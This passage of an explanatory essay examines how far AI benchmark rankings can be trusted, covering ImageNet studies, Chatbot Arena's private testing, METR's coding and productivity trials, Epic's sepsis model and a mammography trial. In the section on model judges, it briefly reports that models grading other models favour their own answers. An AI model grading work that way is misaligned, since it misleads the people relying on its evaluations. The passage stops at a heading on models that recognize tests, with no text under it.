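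The best evidence for stable rankings comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Raji and colleagues criticized as unrepresentative. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. On one version of the new test, none of the top 13 models moved more than one place.

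Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a much bigger change. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with 1,000 new categories, and chose the images automatically from their web captions, with nobody checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known image-recognition model designs from scratch on the new data, with the same budget for tuning each one's settings.

All nine models finished in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as the oldest on both. Nine models can finish in 362,880 orders, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, although a 2012 design would rank below its successors on almost any sensible test. Some of the nine also scored so close together that another training run might have swapped them.

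Salaudeen and Hardt limit their conclusion to benchmarks as a tool for research. If ImageNot had been the standard test in the 2010s, researchers would probably have adopted the same designs. But a correct ranking can still make little difference to someone choosing a model for a particular job. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found that on four of six practical datasets, designs newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no benefit. On those four, a gain of 10 points on ImageNet came with a gain of less than half a point. On several datasets, extra training data or other task-specific improvements helped more than a newer design.

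ImageNet's scores also became less informative for stronger models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a more careful relabelling of the test photographs. The old scores closely tracked accuracy on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did.

### What it takes to support a claim

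Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions a benchmark result must meet to support five kinds of inference about a model's score or rank. The claims in the table are about a hypothetical model A that came first on a medical benchmark.

| Inference | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | A would also lead on new items from the same source | The model is independent of the test items, which are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them |
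| Extrapolation | A would lead on other medical benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualization | A is the best at medical diagnosis | The items capture the task and represent its full range, and the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | No model could do much better than A | The models are varied, there is enough data, and nobody has left out relevant information |
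| Decision | The hospital should use A | The decision rule reflects the benefits and harms, is fair to different groups, and has no bad wider effects |

More ambitious claims must meet more conditions. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find good support for generalization. Extrapolation works for rankings but not for scores, which drop sharply on slightly different pictures.

ImageNet's metric makes conceptualization more doubtful because it lets a model make five guesses per photograph and gives full marks if any of them matches the label. For a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets the point if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but gets nothing if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the dog is standing in a street with a mailbox and a sign. About 20% of the photographs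 have more than one plausible label.

The predictability row is mainly useful when every model does badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American teenagers' lives had turned out. The best prediction of school grades scored only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Grades may be inherently unpredictable, or the data may have been inadequate. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about each, and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had missed, such as a supportive network outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data researchers usually have.

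A hospital told that a model is "ranked first" is being asked to infer the claim in the bottom row of the table from the one in the top row. Even a perfect ranking by accuracy would not show the hospital how to weigh undertriage against overtriage.

### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt himself doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as those of image-recognition models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

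**Unequal preparation.** ImageNet researchers trained their models on the same photographs. Companies train language models on different and mostly secret collections of text, so one model may have been trained on far more material like the test than another. Hardt compares a model with this advantage to a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much this matters with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark as released. They then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, using its practice questions, and ranked them again. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

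$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

After the extra training, average agreement between benchmarks, measured by tau, rose from 0.51 to 0.74. This means that how often two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better fell from roughly 25% to 13%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.56 to 0.82. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks was therefore due to preparation.

All the models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's largest ones. Outsiders also can't always retrain a commercial model. Equal preparation is useful for comparing the underlying models, but a buyer who plans to use a model as delivered may not want this correction, since a model already well prepared for the buyer's work is more useful.

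**Combining many tasks.** Language models can attempt many kinds of tasks, so benchmarks often combine dozens of them into one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats this as an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters.

Suppose models X, Y and Z take nine tasks and are ranked by how often they beat one another. They finish in the order X, Y, Z on four tasks, Y, Z, X on three, and Z, X, Y on two. X and Y each win 10 pairwise comparisons and Z wins 7, so X and Y tie for first.

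A fourth model, W, now enters and finishes immediately behind Y on every task. Y gains nine wins, but X gains only six, because W beats it on three tasks. Y now leads by 19 to 16, although X and Y haven't changed places on a single task. (Zhang and Hardt's paper gives X 17 wins, but the count comes to 16, and Y leads either way.)

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining rankings can prevent this without some other serious defect, such as letting a single voter decide every result. Averaging scores instead of ranks has another problem, which is that errors in one test's answer key can change the overall order. Suppose X gets 90% and 60% on two yes-or-no tests, and Y gets 80% and 68%. X leads on average, by 75 to 74. If somebody replaced half the answers in the first test's key with coin flips, X would be expected to score 70% on that test and Y 65%. X would still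 lead on that test, but Y would now lead overall, by 66.5 to 65.

Zhang and Hardt tested 18 real benchmarks and found that irrelevant changes could disturb the overall ranking more when the tasks disagreed more with one another. They searched for the most disruptive changes, so ordinary ones should disturb it less. A benchmark needs varied tasks to justify a broad claim, but that variety makes its ranking less stable.

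AI agents show a similar pattern. Across the 16 systems in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a single underlying component explained 67.1% of the variation in scores on whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% of the variation on individual tasks. An agent's overall rank is therefore a much weaker guide to how it will do on a particular task than to how it will do on a whole benchmark.

**Models as judges.** Researchers increasingly have models grade other models, because it is hard to find people who can judge the best systems' work. Hardt's essay warns that these judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small set of human judgments. But when the model being graded is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

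### Whether a lead is real

Suppose that model A gets 80% on a benchmark of 500 items and model B gets 77%. If someone knows only these scores, they can treat them as coming from two independent samples of items. The 95% margin for the 3-point difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500} + \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{500}} \approx 0.051,$$

or 5.1 percentage points. A's true advantage could be anywhere from −2.1 to 8.1 points, so B might be the better model.

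But the two models answered the same items, and both probably found many of the same ones easy. A paired comparison ignores the items on which they had the same result. Say that both were right on 360 items, both were wrong on 75, A alone was right on 40, and B alone was right on 25. The margin is now

$$\frac{1.96}{500}\sqrt{40 + 25 - \frac{(40-25)^2}{500}} \approx 0.0315,$$

or 3.15 points. This is much narrower, but the range still runs from −0.15 to 6.15, so A's lead is unproven. With the same proportions, slightly more than 550 items would have been enough to establish it. Without pairing, it would have taken about 1,440. Anyone who publishes each model's result on every item lets readers make the more precise comparison for free.

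These margins account only for the choice of items, not for the different answers a model can give when someone runs it again. If twenty equally good models enter a benchmark, one of them will still come first. The organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge drew many random resamples of their test data to see whether the winner would change. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the winner changed in more than half of the resamples for school grades and in nearly a quarter for a measure of perseverance.

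Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any measure of uncertainty, but some leaderboards print margins of error. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 75.5% ±4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 73.5% ±4.9 on APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, law and consulting. The 2-point gap is smaller than either margin, so it isn't a good reason to choose Sonnet over Opus. If these are 95% margins and the scores are treated as independent, the gap would need to be about 6.8 points to be statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1, in third place, is 6.9 points behind Sonnet.

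### How the choice of tests, weights and setup changes the winner

Even with perfectly precise scores, several companies can claim first place. Here are some invented scores for three models.

| Model | Coding | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 88 | 70 | 70 | 76.0 |
| Birch | 76 | 84 | 71 | 77.0 |
| Cedar | 78 | 72 | 79 | 76.3 |

Birch has the best average. If coding counts double, Alder ranks first with 79.0, and the others each score 76.8. If law counts double instead, Cedar ranks first with 77.0. Alder's maker could also leave out medicine and advertise an average of 79.0, compared with 78.5 for Cedar and 73.5 for Birch. A regulator can penalize a company for a false accuracy claim, but all of these claims would be true.

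Researchers were worried about this before chatbots became popular. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) showed that the choice of tasks could change which method looked best, and argued that whole families of methods might lose support because they didn't suit the popular tests. It also criticized averaging scores across tasks, because a model that does badly on one task may have no chance of ranking first.

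Benchmark makers choose the tasks and weights, and some explain how. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) selected fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. This selection makes sense for an investor, but an insurance company would learn little about its own work from the ranking.

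A combined index also reflects the faults of the benchmarks in it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked six physics benchmarks, including those featured in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Most of the models' supposed mistakes they examined were due to faulty questions, answers or grading. On the physics part of one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists repaired or removed bad questions. Such faults may not change the order of the models, but they can make a strong model's lead look smaller than it is.

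An index can also change over time. The Artificial Analysis index had reached version 5 by October 2026, according to the title of Lambert's *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026). Anyone comparing an old score with a new one should check that both come from the same version.

The test setup can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that requires systems to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

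Astra is 21 points ahead of Fable if you compare each model's highest figure, but almost 9 points behind when both use the same setup. The 100% is an achievement, and it may be more relevant to a customer who can use the adapted setup. But it measures Astra together with that software, and a fair comparison would also give Fable its own adapted setup.

In *Muse Wonder* (October 2026), Meta claimed that its Muse Wonder model had state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, meaning the best results so far. Artificial Analysis gave the model 44 on its Intelligence Index in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026), and gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). These scores rule out reading "state of the art" as "the best model overall", but they don't disprove Meta's claim. The index combines many tests into one number, so a model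 could be the best at certain agent tasks and still be well behind on the index. The 44 also doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, a more capable version that Meta introduced.

Checking such claims requires details that companies often omit. In September 2026, published scores suggested that an earlier Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, was better at agentic coding than GPT-6 and far better than Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026) was sceptical in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* because the companies had disclosed very little about the prompts, tools and surrounding software used to produce the scores.

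### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena was designed to avoid some problems of fixed tests. A visitor types in any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then estimates each model's strength $\beta$ from these "battles", using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

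The site rescales these strengths into Arena scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The estimates are reliable only if the battles are a fair sample of what each model can do.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected random battles from the site and identified which companies' unreleased models were taking part. They found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

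Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, and each score has a 95% margin of error of ±21 points (a standard error of about 10.7), which was typical for the models that Singh and colleagues entered. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the best-scoring copy would look about 21 points better than it is.

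Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. This 17-point gap is well within the Arena's own margins of uncertainty, so the difference in rank meant little. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This experiment is better evidence than the paper's simulation, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the simulated advantage (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another).

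Some companies also got much more data from Arena than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7% combined. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. So a company with more Arena data can move up the leaderboard without making its model much better overall.

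"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 models to voters, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Removing models can make the rankings less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry model used to calculate them relies on all models being linked through battles, either directly or through shared opponents.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of their models less often than its rivals. They disclosed this. It gives them a reason to look for unfairness, but it doesn't explain the counts of private models or the results of the experiment with identical copies.

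The Arena's operators disputed several of the findings. They said they publish a score only for the version a company releases, and that every company may test several versions. The Decoder reported that they particularly rejected the claim that testing more versions automatically gives an advantage. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. They also promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, to label its score "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

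The argument about new votes is partly right, because a lucky score should fall once people vote on the released model. But if the earlier votes still count, a model with 2,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would keep about half of its lucky advantage. New votes also can't remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena visitors like best, since that version does win more battles, though it may be no better at anything else. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first reply didn't address unpublished scores, which would have shown the public how well companies were doing at building useful models.

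The model ranked on a leaderboard may differ from the one people can use. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Users were puzzled by the high ranking because they didn't find the model very good.

### Making selection visible

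Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish the score of every version a company submits, with no option to withdraw it. They also want a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. They further recommend retiring open and commercial models at equal rates, choosing which models to show voters based on how uncertain the models' scores are, and listing every model the site removes. Publishing all the scores would matter most, because readers could then see whether a first place was the best of 2 attempts or of 27.

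The same idea applies to ordinary benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working to improve AI evaluation, has created a shared format for results called Every Eval Ever. It has fields for who ran a test, whether they are connected to the model's developer, how they accessed the model, which settings they used, and what the score means. It can also include the result for each item. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, records like these would show which setup produced the 100% and which produced the 70.3%. In the example with 500 items, the item results would let anyone calculate the margin of 3.15 points instead of relying on the margin of 5.1.

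A shared format can't reveal tests that a company ran and never submitted. Revealing them would require companies to commit in advance to the tests, weights and setup they will report, much as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. A hospital can do this on a small scale without waiting for the industry. Before inviting vendors to compete, it can write down which cases it will use, how much each kind of error will count and how many attempts each product gets, and require every vendor to accept those terms before anyone sees a score.

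## How well test scores predict results in use

A hospital that tests every vendor's product on the same terms learns which one does best on its test cases. But patients depend on nurses using the product on a busy ward, where results can be much worse than in the test.

Test items are usually complete and tidy, while a real triage note may be full of abbreviations and omit the patient's medication. Users may forget to mention a symptom or ignore good advice. The product may run inside different software from the tested version, and the patients, the hospital's procedures and the model itself can change after purchase. Most scores also count every error equally, whether a case is rated as less urgent than it is or more urgent.

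Even modest losses at each step add up. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the facts, users supply all the facts 70% of the time, and they follow the right advice 60% of the time. If nobody succeeds by any other route, the success rate is

$$0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.40.$$

A perfect model would raise this only to 42%. Getting users to follow the advice 80% of the time would raise it to 53%, without any change to the model's benchmark score.

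### Members of the public with a chatbot

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led a study of this problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine, describes an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

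| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The conversations help explain why. Participants often left out details from the scenario, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but the participant didn't include it in their answer.

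The gap was about 60 percentage points for naming a condition but only 12 for choosing what to do, partly because the models alone weren't very good at choosing what to do. That choice usually matters more for a patient than the diagnosis. A benchmark that only tests diagnosis would therefore miss both the models' weaker judgement about urgency and the trouble people have using them.

The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations in which another model played the patient did so. The second finding is more worrying, because simulated users are the obvious alternative to recruiting a thousand people.

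The participants were reading about an illness rather than experiencing it, and a person in pain might describe it better or worse. The three models also date from 2024. Follow-up questions from newer models may be better, which could help a lot, but a higher exam score is no evidence of that. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with newer models to find out.

### Code that passes the tests

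Software maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, care about more than whether code passes its tests. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made an early attempt to measure the difference between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards. It had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

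The agent passed tests on new, real tasks about as often as METR's own benchmark would have predicted. On that benchmark, the same model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person an hour, and the real tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

The agent's test pass rate was a poor guide to how often its code would be ready to use. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could go into the project without changes, though four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time the maintainers had needed to do the tasks themselves. If that rough estimate is right, the unfinished code could still have saved a lot of work.

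In a larger study, METR (2026) had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later stopped recommending. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency.

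That adjustment matters because the maintainers were also strict with people. They reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's patches accepted}}{0.68}.$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

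The 24-point figure depends on two assumptions that could make it too large. Some maintainers may have recognized the old human patches and judged them more leniently, which would raise the 68% and lower every model's adjusted rate. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a check of 27 tasks, it found only one where a good patch had failed the tests, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found dozens of tests that were too strict. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap, since the maintainers complained that some patches didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and many were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

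Test scores could also fail to reflect the main change from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks in the sample, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality.

It is unclear whether the gap was narrowing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points (with a standard error of 12.1) when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. None of the models is newer than September 2025. Each had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems, so the results don't show that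 the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

A developer can fix an imperfect patch, so even code that no maintainer would accept might save time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in a randomized trial with 16 developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

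The result was the percentage change in the time a task took:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they were free to ignore it whenever they thought it wouldn't help. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted larger cuts, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

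The developers were experts working on very large codebases with strict standards, where an outsider's help is probably least useful. Becker and colleagues say the result does not apply to software development in general or to later models. But people in other fields may misjudge a tool's effect as these developers did, so a hospital whose nurses say that a triage assistant saves them time still has to measure whether it does.

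The follow-up shows that such a result can quickly go out of date and can be hard to replace. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

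The newer estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include no effect. The estimates probably also understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

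*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much.

Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable but less rigorous. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) reported that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into its public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, the accepted work would have taken an experienced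 developer more than 24 hours without AI. The changes had passed review, so this evidence avoids the main weakness of a test score. But other AI models estimated the hours, the project belongs to a company that sells coding models, and there was no comparison group.

Newer models have therefore probably turned the slowdown into a speedup for many developers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the speedup is, and it can't be calculated from a rise in SWE-bench scores.

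### A sepsis alarm at different hospitals

The problem is older than language models. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

A team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on past patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021. They measured its AUC, which here is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

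According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of patients. Those figures imply that about 6,900 stays had an alert and 843 of them involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case.

Epic's calculations were correct, but its developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh told the University of Michigan that the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. A doctor learns nothing new from an alert at that point. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition of sepsis and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after treatment had begun.

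Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 for the outside evaluations of this first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and this time later testing supported the company's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in real time. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and they found 0.82 to 0.92. The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems, possibly in part because each had first adjusted it using its own past records.

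The hospitals still had many false alarms despite a good AUC. The table shows the results when each hospital system set its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Risk score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

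MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, where the AUC was lower. The reason is that sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If $p$ is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)},$$

where sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert and specificity is the share of other patients who don't. Michigan had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, so the formula gives 0.13. A hospital that knew only the AUC could not work this out, and one that copied Michigan's alert level of 14 from another hospital's 37, or the reverse, would get a very different number of alerts.

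Whether 13% is good enough depends on how much time the alerts take and how much they help. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert, Michigan would spend about 77 minutes of nursing time for every real case. That might be well worth it if the alert comes hours before anyone would have noticed, but a waste if the doctor already knew. Among the cases the model caught, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the hospital system. The study did not test whether the alerts led to better treatment or fewer deaths.

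It also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. A hospital that wants help with its most urgent patients should ask about this group first.

According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out. Performance fell less for another sepsis model, TREWS. *Transforming sepsis management* lists the model's AUC as 0.97 in its developers' own data and 0.88 in a test at five hospitals, where about 27% of its alerts were right.

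### A trial with 105,934 women

The best evidence that AI can help in real use comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

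The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors find before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is 12% fewer, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that standard.

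AI reading also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the rate of false alarms did not rise. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

The rise in detection needs careful reading. Sensitivity in this trial is

$$\frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}.$$

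The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, not the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would have led to needless treatment. This is less of a concern because the improvement was in invasive cancers, but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

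Gommers and colleagues compared two ways of running a screening programme, which is the choice a health service faces. A test set of old mammograms could have measured how often the AI spots a known cancer, but not how radiologists would respond to the AI's marks or whether it was safe to have one radiologist read an image instead of two. Random assignment should also have made the two groups alike in everything except the reading. If one hospital had used AI and another hadn't, any difference might have been due to the patients or the staff.

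This kind of evidence is slow and expensive to gather. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the results came out in January 2026. A vendor might replace its software several times in that period, and the old result may not apply to the new versions. The trial also covers only one system in one country. A health service where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would start from a different standard of care.

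The trial is good evidence that AI can improve a medical service, but it doesn't show that a benchmark would have predicted the improvement. Showing that would require comparing test scores with field results across many products. The studies of coding models and sepsis alarms come closer, and suggest that scores predict well when the test and the use share the same inputs and the same definition of success. METR's benchmark predicted whether code would pass tests, and Epic's second round of testing predicted its sepsis alarm's AUC. The scores failed to predict the next step, whether a maintainer would accept the code or a nurse would respond to the alert.

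### Models that recognize tests

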